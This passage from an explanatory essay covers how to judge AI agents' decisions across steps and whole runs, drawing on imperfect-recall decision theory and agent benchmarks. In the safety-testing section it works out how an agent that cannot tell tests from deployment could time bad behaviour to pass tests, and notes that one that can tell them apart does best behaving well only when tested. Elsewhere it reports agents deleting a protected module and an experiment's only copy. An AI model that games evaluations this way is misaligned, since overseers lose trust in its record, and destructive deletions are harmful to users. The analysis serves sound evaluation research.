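A plan can also be out of date because the agent has lost the reasons for it. In the experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, the agent's history held at most 16 observations, but the best agent averaged 23 steps between plans (the median was 14). An agent could therefore still be following a plan after the observations behind it had dropped out of its history.

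The same thing happens between sessions. Suppose the agent chose Alder because the program was going to run nightly over thousands of files, but its progress log contains only the line "Use Alder. Do not change." In the next session, the user mentions that the program will now run once a month on a single file. The agent ought to reconsider, but with only that line to go on, it can't tell that this news matters. It may follow the note even though the reason for it no longer holds, or ignore the note and compare the libraries from scratch. Either response could pass the momentary standard.

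A better entry would be: "Use Alder because the job runs nightly over thousands of files. Reconsider if that changes or if a test fails." This entry is one line longer, and the agent can tell from it when to trust the decision. The entry should also include anything the plan depends on. In one of Paglieri and colleagues' examples, an agent's sensible plan for making an item failed because the agent had not checked that it had access to the furnace it needed.

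An agent can benefit from a recorded plan it didn't make. After both stages of training, Paglieri and colleagues' agent followed human-written plans well enough to collect a diamond and complete Crafter, which it never did on its own, though the successful run they illustrate came after about 20 attempts. This fits Hedden's view that it shouldn't matter to an agent whether a plan came from its earlier self or from someone else.

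Losing an instruction is more serious than losing a reason. Suppose the user says at the start that the agent must not delete a working module without asking. The summary from a later compaction describes the program and the libraries but omits this rule, and the agent deletes the module without asking. The agent has not revised anything. It may change its own plans for good reasons, but only the user can withdraw the instruction, and the user has not. On the episode standard, the deletion is a fault in the run even if Birch was the better library.

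As with the upload of the sales data, the momentary standard may excuse the agent, but the excuse is weaker if the agent can see that it is working from a summary. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the summary left out a rule against deletion, that breaking that rule would mean a loss of 100 points for the user, and that asking would mean a loss of 1. Deleting without asking has an expected loss of 5 points from this risk alone, so the agent should ask. The same calculation would not justify asking before every harmless edit.

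A developer can prevent such losses by keeping standing instructions in a separate file, as OpenAI advises for Codex, and loading them into every new context. If an agent breaks an instruction, an assessor should compare the context before and after the summary to see whether the summary omitted the instruction or the agent ignored it.

### A checklist for revisions

To judge a change of plan, an assessor should first find the output in which the agent adopted the old plan and the reason it gave, then look for anything between that output and the revision that could justify the change. The checks below also work for an agent that kept its plan, since new evidence or a trigger may have given it a reason to change.

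| What the record contains | What to check | Momentary standard | Episode standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Whether it bears on the reason for the plan, and whether the agent could still read it | The revision passes if everything in the context now supports it | The revision passes if the new evidence explains the change |
| Changed costs | What finishing each plan would cost from here, leaving out what the agent has already spent | The revision passes if the new plan is now better after the cost of switching | The revision passes, though an earlier output may be at fault if the agent should have foreseen the cost |
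| A stated trigger | Whether the agent or developer set the condition beforehand, and whether it was met | The revision passes if following the trigger still makes sense | The revision passes if the trigger was a good rule to adopt in advance |
| None of these | Whether the agent's earlier reasons were still in its context, and whether copies of the run also change plans | The revision may pass if the evidence permits either plan | The revision fails the pattern version, and frequent changes across copies count against the policy |

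A change in the user's priorities counts as new evidence about what the user wants. An unprompted change in the agent's own priorities belongs in the last row, as do all three switches in the library run. If the agent had said at step 3 that it would change libraries after a failed speed test, and a test had then failed at step 8, the switch at step 9 would belong in the third row and meet both standards.

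## Judging an agent that cannot tell which step it is at

An agent that has lost a test result or an instruction can usually still tell how far it has got with its task, but it can't when its context is identical to what it read at an earlier step. To judge such an agent, an assessor has to decide what the agent should believe about which step it is at, and how much of the run its current choice affects.

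### Forgetting and absentmindedness

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent has lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision but knows which decision it now faces, so it can follow different rules at its first and second decisions. An absentminded agent can't tell whether it has already faced the present decision, so it has to follow the same rule each time. If that rule is random, the agent makes a fresh draw each time with the same probabilities.

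Suppose the library agent chooses a file format at step 3, and the system deletes the record of that choice before step 9, when the agent writes the program that reads the files. The agent still knows that it is writing that program, so it is only forgetful. If a fault instead restarts the agent with its original context after every step, the agent can't tell whether it is choosing the format for the first time or the fifth, so it is absentminded.

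Software agents can meet either problem when someone deletes data on purpose. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions a driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a serious mistake. It has to estimate how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it to store anything about the driver. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learns about unsuitable people. If it also deletes its record of approaching them, it may approach the same person again without knowing.

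If an assessor treats copies that share no memory as one agent, that agent also has gaps in its memory, because each copy lacks what the others know. It is forgetful if the copies' contexts show which job each one has, and absentminded if one copy acts after another in an identical context. Safety testers deliberately create identical contexts, because an agent that can tell a simulation from real use may behave well only in the simulation.

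An agent may also lose track of which step it is at even with a complete log in its context. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, point out that a driver may remember every junction and still fail to work out that the current one is the seventeenth. On the momentary standard, the same mistake by the agent would be a fault in its reasoning, since the answer was in its context.

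### When every step passes and the policy fails

In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which an agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. Choosing left twice scores 1, choosing right twice scores 2, and a mismatch scores 0. The agent always knows which choice it is making, so it is not absentminded.

Suppose the agent's policy is to go left both times. At either step, it expects to go left at the other, so going left yields 1 and going right yields 0. Each choice is therefore the best available with the other held fixed, yet going right both times would yield 2. The gap can be as large as we like, because the argument still holds if we replace the 2 with 1,000.

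Two people who couldn't talk to each other might get stuck in the same way, which fits Hedden's claim that an agent should treat itself at other times like other people. But his comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't apply here, because the agent has the same goal at both steps and only needs to coordinate its actions.

Under the momentary standard, whether the agent has made a mistake depends on why it expects to go left at its other choice. If it knows the payoffs and has no evidence about that choice, it could reason that an agent like itself would see that right is better, and go right. If it goes left with no reason to expect that it will also go left at the other choice, an assessor can find the mistake in a single output. But if the developer's instructions say "go left unless told otherwise", the expectation is sound and both outputs meet the standard. The run still fails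 under the policy version, because the instruction was wrong.

An assessor can also measure the loss from a bad step either at that step or before the run. Suppose the agent does remember its first choice. It nearly always goes right, but one time in a hundred it goes left by accident, then goes right and gets nothing. At that second step, going right loses 1 point. Before the run, the expected loss from this habit is only 0.01 points, because the agent rarely goes left first. Tewolde and colleagues argue that the measure taken before the run suits AI agents better. A developer certainly needs that measure when deciding what to repair first, but an assessor who wants to know whether that particular output was reasonable needs the one taken at the step.

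### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced a harder problem, absentmindedness, with a story. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he has to take the second highway exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

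If he has to choose one act in advance, he should continue, since always continuing gets 1 and always exiting gets 0. He can do better by leaving it to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at any exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he reaches the motel with probability *p*². The value of his policy is therefore

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

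This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give 1.25.

Piccione and Rubinstein, following earlier work by John Isbell, prove that randomising can't beat the best fixed choices for an agent that is only forgetful. An absentminded agent, however, may need to randomise. A model that always takes its highest-scoring token does the same thing whenever it reads the same context, so in the driver's position it could never get home.

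Suppose the driver planned always to continue and now reaches an exit. Under that plan he is certain to meet both exits, so he thinks this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth half of 0 plus half of 4, or 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He now has an apparent reason to abandon the plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't foresee in the bar and still wants the same things.

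Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. If he follows the best policy, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so his credence that he is at the first should be 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 0.6. If he now picks a new probability *q* of continuing, for this exit and any later one, he expects

0.6 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*q*)

This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at *q* = 2/3. By this calculation, the policy that was best in the bar is no longer best on the road.

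### What the driver can change

The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver is assuming too much control. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a survey of the responses to their puzzle, report their argument that the driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given, and he knows that he will follow the same reasoning at both.

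With behaviour at the other exit fixed at *p* = 2/3, the calculation comes out differently:

| Choice now | Value if this is the first exit (0.6) | Value if this is the second exit (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from a policy that sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. This is true only at this value of *p*, because exiting would look better if he were more likely to continue, and continuing would look better if he were less likely to.

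Barton Lipman, another respondent, described a driver who controls the exit he is at and all later ones, but not any he has passed. The only policy such a driver would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. An agent that reasons this way is consistent at every step, but its expected payoff from the bar is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, equally likely to act first. They could both continue with probability 2/3, but the model also has an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver can't do this, because he follows the same rule at both exits. A developer running two copies of an agent could do it by giving them different names and instructions, even if nobody knows which copy will act first.

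Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that any of these replies settles the matter. They asked why a driver should believe that changing his mind at this exit is a single event that doesn't affect what he does when he faces identical circumstances again. For software, the answer is fairly clear. The same model reading the same context assigns the same probabilities to its outputs, so it can't give an output a probability of 2/3 at one visit and 1/3 at the next. Its action at each visit is a separate random draw that doesn't affect the draw at the other. The assumption of Aumann and his colleagues therefore holds for the draws but not for the probabilities.

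### Two decision theories and the beliefs that go with them

Philosophers associate the two assumptions with *causal decision theory* and *evidential decision theory*. Under the causal theory, an agent judges an act by what the act would bring about. Under the evidential theory, it judges an act by what it should expect given that it performs the act, including things the act indicates but does not cause. An absentminded agent that reasons causally treats a change of behaviour now as a single departure from its policy, while one that reasons evidentially takes the change as a sign that it behaves in the new way at every visit, past and future.

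Each theory needs matching beliefs, and the Sleeping Beauty problem is the standard case for comparing them. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and at the second waking she has forgotten the first. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of all wakings follow heads. The general version divides the probability of reaching a step by the expected number of visits to all steps that look the same, which is how the driver got 0.6. Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed. The general version, double halving, takes the probabilities that whole runs had before the start and rules out only the runs in which the present situation never arises.

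Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, examines the idea of testing such beliefs by the decisions they recommend. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay *c* for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed tails. A policy of always buying loses *c* after heads and gains 2(1 − *c*) after tails, so it is worthwhile at any price below 2/3. These are the prices she would accept on waking:

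| Beliefs | Decision theory | Expected gain from buying | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Causal | 2/3 − *c* | 2/3 |
| Double halving | Evidential | 1/2 × (−*c*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *c*) | 2/3 |
| Thirding | Evidential | 1/3 × (−*c*) + 2/3 × 2(1 − *c*) | 4/5 |
| Double halving | Causal | 1/2 − *c* | 1/2 |

Beauty counts the second waking in her beliefs if she is a thirder, and in the consequences if she reasons evidentially. She has to count it exactly once. If she counts it twice, she will pay 0.75 for the ticket and lose 0.125 on average. If she never counts it, she will turn down the ticket at 0.6, even though it is worth buying at that price. The two combinations that count it once recommend the same purchases, so this bet can't show which of them has the right beliefs.

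The same pairing works for the driver. With thirding and causal reasoning, he gets the table of Aumann and his colleagues. With double halving and evidential reasoning, his beliefs about the whole trip stay the same as they were in the bar, because he was certain to reach an exit. Any change to *p* applies to both exits, so he maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² again and keeps *p* at 2/3. The conflict arose because his original calculation mixed the two approaches, combining thirding with the assumption that his choice affects later exits but not earlier ones.

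### What the step-level tests guarantee

Each combination gives a test for a policy, which passes if the agent would have no reason to change what it does in any situation the policy can lead to. Game theorists call such a policy an equilibrium, because the agent's separate decisions are stable in the way that several players' decisions can be.

Tewolde and colleagues use and re-prove a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A policy with the highest expected value before the run always passes the evidential test, and any policy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. So an absentminded agent that pairs its beliefs and decision theory correctly never has to choose between following the best policy and acting reasonably at each step. In this respect it is better off than a resolute agent whose priorities have changed, which can keep to its plan only by acting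 against its current preferences.

Neither implication works in reverse. In the matching game, going left both times passes both tests. The two tests can differ only when an agent is absentminded. Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a driver who gets 6 if he continues twice and then exits, and nothing otherwise. If his policy is always to exit, he must be at the first exit. Continuing once would still get him nothing, because he would leave at the next exit, so the policy passes the causal test. It fails the evidential test because tossing a coin at every exit would get him 6 × 1/8, or 0.75, on average.

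The causal test is the weaker one because it checks only first-order effects. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a policy passes it exactly when no slight change in the probabilities has a positive first-order effect on the policy's value. For the original driver, the slope of that value is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. For the driver who always exits, a small probability *p* of continuing adds about 6*p*² to the value. The slope is therefore zero at *p* = 0, and a search that only follows the slope can stop there even though the value rises as *p* increases.

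With several players, there may be no set of policies in which each player's policy is best given the others'. Tewolde and colleagues imagine a footballer who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again as she kicks. She can score only if her picks match. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper will block it. If she picks at random, her picks differ half the time, so against a goalkeeper who also guesses, she would do better to always pick one side. But policies that pass the causal test still exist. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) proved that every finite game has step-level equilibria of this general kind.

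### How hard it is to find the best policy

A developer could avoid the weaknesses of step-level tests by looking for the best policy directly. Halpern and Pass take a similar view in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, where players choose their strategies before the game starts and are then committed to them. Fast methods for finding the best policy exist when the agent has perfect recall. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve many well-known problems that have no known fast solution.

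One of Tewolde and colleagues' proofs shows why finding the best policy is hard. It starts with a logic puzzle made of many clauses, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Solving the puzzle means determining whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies every clause. The proof turns this puzzle into a game in which the agent faces a randomly chosen clause and has to call each of its three letters true or false, one at a time. The agent sees only the current letter and has forgotten any earlier ones. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause. Since it can't tell which clause it is in, it has to treat a letter the same way in every clause, so it can be sure of getting 1 only if one assignment satisfies them all. Anyone who could always find the best policy could therefore solve the puzzle. This agent is forgetful but not absentminded, so the problem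 is hard even without absentmindedness.

Policies that pass the causal test are easier to find. According to the 2024 paper, a fast method exists if a modest error is acceptable. For the evidential test, the paper gives one only when the number of acts available in each situation is limited. "Fast" is relative to the number of points in the tree of all possible runs, and a language-model agent's tree is far too large to write down. An assessor therefore can't reasonably fault an agent or its developer just for missing the best policy. It makes more sense to ask whether they missed a better policy they could have found, such as going right in the matching game.

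In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published a benchmark of 61 problems to find out how hard such problems are in practice. In some, a tester simulates an agent before deploying it. In others, an agent searches for suitable people under privacy rules, as in a game of Battleship where the player forgets every miss. The rest are random. The researchers set a four-hour time limit for most problems.

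Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on 27.9 per cent of the problems, all of them fairly small. The other programs searched only for policies that pass the causal test. Some used regret matching, which repeatedly shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far. A common version of it met the researchers' standard for passing the test on 90.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.1 per cent for ordinary gradient descent. It found a policy at least as good as any other program's on 70.5 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent for gradient descent. AMSGrad, a more refined gradient method, passed most often, on 98.4 per cent, but the researchers had picked its best result from 27 settings, whereas regret matching needs no tuning.

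In the published selection of results, these programs found the best policy whenever Gurobi had established which one was best, usually in a small fraction of the time. They did worse on a random problem with about 42,000 points in its tree, where Gurobi hadn't finished but had already found a policy worth 0.69, while the typical result for the best of the other programs was 0.65. The researchers also constructed a case in which all the slope-following and regret-matching methods end up with a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. So the matching game's problem occurs in larger examples too, though less often than the theory alone might suggest. None of the 61 problems involves a language model.

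### What remembering is worth

Often the better remedy is to restore the missing information. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as what a player gets with perfect recall divided by what it gets without it. Perfect recall here restores only what the player once knew. In one of the paper's examples, it raises the player's best result from 2/3 to 3/2, a ratio of 2.25. Telling the player everything would raise that result to 2, but part of the gain would come from learning the outcome of a chance event the player had never seen.

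Recall triples the driver's expected payoff, from 4/3 to 4, because a driver who knows whether he has passed an exit can always get home. In the matching game, recall adds nothing if the agent already follows the best policy, which is to go right both times and needs no memory. Berker and colleagues prove that a single agent that plays optimally can lose from imperfect recall only through absentmindedness or chance events. As an example of a chance event, suppose a user is equally likely to ask for either of two file formats, and the agent forgets which before it writes the file. It will be right half the time, so recall would double its success rate.

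Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver can't make notes. Many software agents can, so they should be judged differently. An agent in the driver's position that can save a file should write "one exit passed" when it continues, and look for that line at each exit. If it could have done this and didn't, the omission is already a fault under the momentary standard, because one line of text would have raised its expected result from 4/3 to 4. If it couldn't save anything, a single run is weak evidence of how well it chose, because even under the best policy the driver takes the wrong exit in a third of his trips and gets home in only two out of nine. An assessor would have to restart many copies from the same context and compare the fraction that continue to the ideal 2/3.

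It is less clear what to save when space is limited. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing which information to restore, within a fixed limit, is NP-hard even for someone who can look up the best policy for any given choice of information. Calculating the value of recall is also NP-hard. A developer writing compaction instructions therefore can't expect a general rule that always keeps the most useful facts, but a counter or a list of finished steps takes so little space that the developer can include it without any calculation.

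### When remembering makes things worse

A single agent can always ignore what it remembers, so recall can't lower the value of its best policy. But other people may respond to what an agent can remember. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice is considering letting an investment bot manage her money after a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, she finds out, leaves and receives a little compensation, but if it cheats afterwards, it gets away with everything.

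A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over does best to be honest throughout, because an attempt to cheat might fall within the trial. Alice can work this out, so she trusts the bot and both gain. A bot with perfect recall would be honest during the trial and then take the money. Alice would expect this and never start, so both would end up worse off.

Safety tests rely on the same effect. Suppose a developer tests an agent once and deploys it only if it behaves well, in a context that looks exactly like the test. In deployment the agent gets 1 for behaving well and 10 for behaving badly, and if it fails the test it gets nothing. This is the driver's problem again, with 10 in place of 4. If *g* is the probability that the agent behaves well, its policy is worth *g*(10 − 9*g*), which is highest at *g* = 5/9. With *n* tests in a row, the value is *g*ⁿ(10 − 9*g*), and the best *g* rises:

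| Number of tests | Best probability of behaving well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 9 or more | 1 |

With nine tests, an agent that strongly prefers to behave badly still does best by never doing so. A good record is therefore weak evidence of the agent's preferences. With five tests, the same agent passes all of them about 68 per cent of the time, and when it does, it behaves badly in about 7 per cent of deployments.

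This reasoning depends on the agent being unable to tell a test from deployment. Tewolde and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose software recognised emissions tests and changed how its diesel cars ran during them. An agent that finds one reliable difference between tests and deployment is no longer absentminded. Its best policy is then to behave well in every test and badly in deployment, however many tests it has to pass.

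## Measuring agents by output and by episode

Studies of agent performance usually report either the share of outputs that pass some test or the share of episodes (whole runs) that do. The two scores can differ greatly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as the researchers named one word at a time. A model that makes a mistake at the third word and adds correctly for the next 97 has updated the total correctly 99 times out of 100, but it has failed the task because every total from the third word on is wrong.

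In less tidy tasks, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. They counted a step as an error if the agent committed itself to something that was wrong on the evidence it had at that point (as under the momentary standard) and that took the task off course. These labels miss some failures of rationality, because an unreasonable choice that did the task no harm would not count.

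Scores per episode usually record only whether the final result passes a check, which differs from the episode standard. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run counted as solved. Across their runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions, none necessary for the task and three-quarters irreversible. They call each step of the disk-space run locally reasonable, which seems generous. If the agent never found out what the directory held, it ignored an obvious risk, and the deletion fails the momentary standard too.

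The average outcome score over many runs estimates a policy's value if the check covers everything the user cares about. An assessor has to read the record to apply the pattern version of the episode standard.

### From single steps to whole runs

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and it never repairs them, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps. The number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*, which is about 69 at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy per output therefore makes the episodes it can complete half the time about ten times as long.

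Sinha and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, and their experiment shows one way it fails. Nearly all their models handled the first word almost perfectly. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell as the run went on, and within 15 turns even the best one, Qwen3-32B, was right about the total less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more mistakes there were in a model's history, the more it made at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

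Under the momentary standard, each of these copied mistakes is a fault, because the model had the numbers it needed in its context and was able to add them. An assessor who scores each output separately might count fifty errors in a run that has only one thing wrong with it.

Errors also cluster in realistic tasks. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. The figures for computer use were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Some of this clustering may occur only because harder tasks produce more errors throughout.

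Clustering makes flawless runs more common than the average error rate suggests. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was correct. With the software-engineering figures, about 4.8 per cent of steps would then be wrong in the long run. The average run in that domain has 28 steps. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 25 per cent of runs of that length would be flawless. With clustering, 43 per cent would be.

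Recovery from mistakes matters even more. Of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, 30.5 per cent still solved the task, ranging from 19 per cent in computer use to 72 per cent in software engineering. If 37 per cent of runs are flawless and all of those succeed, an agent that recovers in 72 per cent of the others has an overall success rate of 82 per cent, and one that recovers in 19 per cent has a rate of 49 per cent. Real agents do somewhat worse than this, because about 43 per cent of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

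Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software-engineering agents usually overlooked their mistakes, but failing tests exposed them. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but couldn't fix it. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them. Where feedback is good, repairs account for much of agents' success. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), the agent made and then repaired an error in between 39 and 44 per cent of successful runs on 36 tasks.

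The agent often already has the evidence it needs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to its origin. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, an agent had this evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. An agent that does either fails both standards. No person has checked these labels, although in 59 per cent of the runs where a comparison was possible, the model placed the origin within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked.

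### Taking a reward early

Giving agents the same choice at every step makes it easier to see when they go wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, which offered children a small treat now or a larger one if they waited. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or takes a reward of 1, which ends the run. If it waits to the end, it gets 2. The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight model families, using small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied whether agents could see what others were doing, whether they had to question themselves first, and what character the instructions gave them.

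Agents waited an average of 16.5 steps, so about 99 per cent of their outputs were decisions to wait. But they took the reward early in an average of 17.6 per cent of runs, so only 82 per cent of runs ended with the larger reward.

A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The overall curve dropped by 6.2 percentage points at the first step and then fell slowly, with about 0.7 per cent of the remaining agents giving in at each step. GPT-4o-mini's curve was nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell sharply at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B agents were more likely to give in early or late than in the middle. The overall curve would have flattened even if no agent had become more patient, because the least patient agents give in first.

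On the momentary standard, taking the reward early is irrational for an agent that wants to maximize its reward and believes the rules. According to *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), which uses the same task, the smaller reward is 1 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent loses nothing by waiting one more step. Even an agent that doubts it will hold out for the larger reward can take the 1 at the next step.

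Steady discounting could excuse some of these choices, but only when the agent takes the 1 early. An agent that values rewards 5 per cent less for each step of delay would value the final 2 at about 0.7 at the start, so it should take the 1. With 13 steps left, it would value the final 2 at just over 1, so it should wait.

The agent may also have a different goal. At any given step, agents told to act as a child had 8.65 times the odds of taking the reward compared with agents told to act as an adult, and agents told to act as a senior had 5.6 times the odds. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that these instructions may have changed what the agents were trying to do. An agent that eats the marshmallow at once may be successfully following its instruction to act as a child.

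The pattern version counts most clearly against an agent that waits fifteen steps and then takes the reward, because it has reversed its decision with no new information except that time has passed. An agent that takes the reward at the first step has no earlier decision to contradict. Under the policy version, only the end of the survival curve matters, which is the share of runs that last to the end. Every run earns 1, and those that last to the end earn 1 more. The average was 1.82 out of a possible 2.

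Some outputs also look faulty on their own. Just before taking the reward, a few agents wrote both that they should wait and that they would eat. This happened in 0.4 per cent of the explanations with the fewest argument words, such as "because" and "but", and in 1.9 per cent of those with the most. But the researchers identified these cases by searching for phrases, so the count could include agents that were only weighing the two options.

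### Longer memory and less cooperation

More information can lead to worse results. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. Copies of a model played each game for up to 500 rounds, knowing that after each round there was a 99 per cent chance of another. They were told to aim for long-term reward and could read the decisions from between 0 and 80 previous rounds.

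Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These are some of the cooperation rates in the trust game, in per cent:

| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |

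All four models cooperated even less with no history than with 80 rounds of it, so the results don't support giving agents no memory. The question is why seeing more than a few rounds usually reduced cooperation.

Liu and colleagues first showed that length wasn't the whole explanation. They kept 80 rounds in the context but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation, and cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. This doesn't show that the models had been irrational before, because 78 rounds of cooperation are good evidence that a partner will cooperate, and many betrayals are evidence that it won't.

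Two other tests give more direct evidence of how the models used their memory. When an agent that could see 80 rounds played one that could see only 2, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. When the researchers told models to answer without reasoning, cooperation usually stayed higher. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated every time without reasoning and 6.9 per cent of the time with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that models often use the reasoning to list old betrayals, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

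They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game and from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it was not trained on. But 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever happens.

An agent that retaliates after a long run of betrayals can pass the momentary standard if it has good reason to expect more. It fails if it hasn't considered whether cooperating might restore trust, since it expects about 100 more rounds and would lose little reward by testing its partner in a few of them. Under the policy version, the models that stopped cooperating did badly. Gemma's average reward in the trust game fell from 8.59 with 2 rounds of history to 5.19 with 80.

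The study therefore mainly suggests a problem with how models use memory. An agent can ignore old rounds, and some models mentioned betrayals in up to 90 per cent of their reasoning and still cooperated. A developer who can't change how a model reasons may do better to show it only the last few rounds and keep the rest in a file. That could be risky with other partners. Every agent in the main experiments played copies of itself, so the results don't show how an agent with a short memory would do against someone trying to exploit it.

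### What training rewards

Developers build a standard into an agent when they decide what to reward in training. *STEP* (2025), a paper on training agents, describes a run as a series of states and rewards, always with a reward at the end but not necessarily along the way. If developers reward only the final result, they favour policies that do well on average, as in the policy version. Rewarding each output is closer to the momentary standard, provided the scorer considers only what the agent could have known.

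When the only reward comes at the end, the training method has to divide the credit among the outputs. A common method, which Rahman and colleagues also use, generates several attempts at the same task and gives each one this credit:

(its reward − the average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose one of four attempts at the library task succeeds and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The successful attempt gets a credit of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. In the basic version of the method, every token in an attempt receives the same credit. If the successful agent switched libraries three times, training reinforces the switches as strongly as the working code. Over many attempts, training corrects this if switching makes failure more likely. But if the final check ignores wasted work, the reward does not discourage it.

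Rewards for individual steps could discourage it, but someone or something has to score the steps. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8 per cent in software engineering and 32.3 per cent in computer use. A scorer can also learn to exploit its reward. If that reward is the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps, it can get 0.5 by calling every step correct.

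The researchers avoided this problem when they trained Scout, a small model that looks for mistakes. For failed runs, they multiplied the two accuracies instead of averaging them, so calling every step correct scored 0. This step score made up 70 per cent of Scout's reward, and the other 30 per cent depended on whether it judged the run as a whole correctly. They then gave Scout several runs of each task and had it pick one. These are the success rates, in per cent:

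| Benchmark | One run chosen at random | Run chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (computer use) | 81.8 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench (software engineering) | 75.6 | 78.0 |
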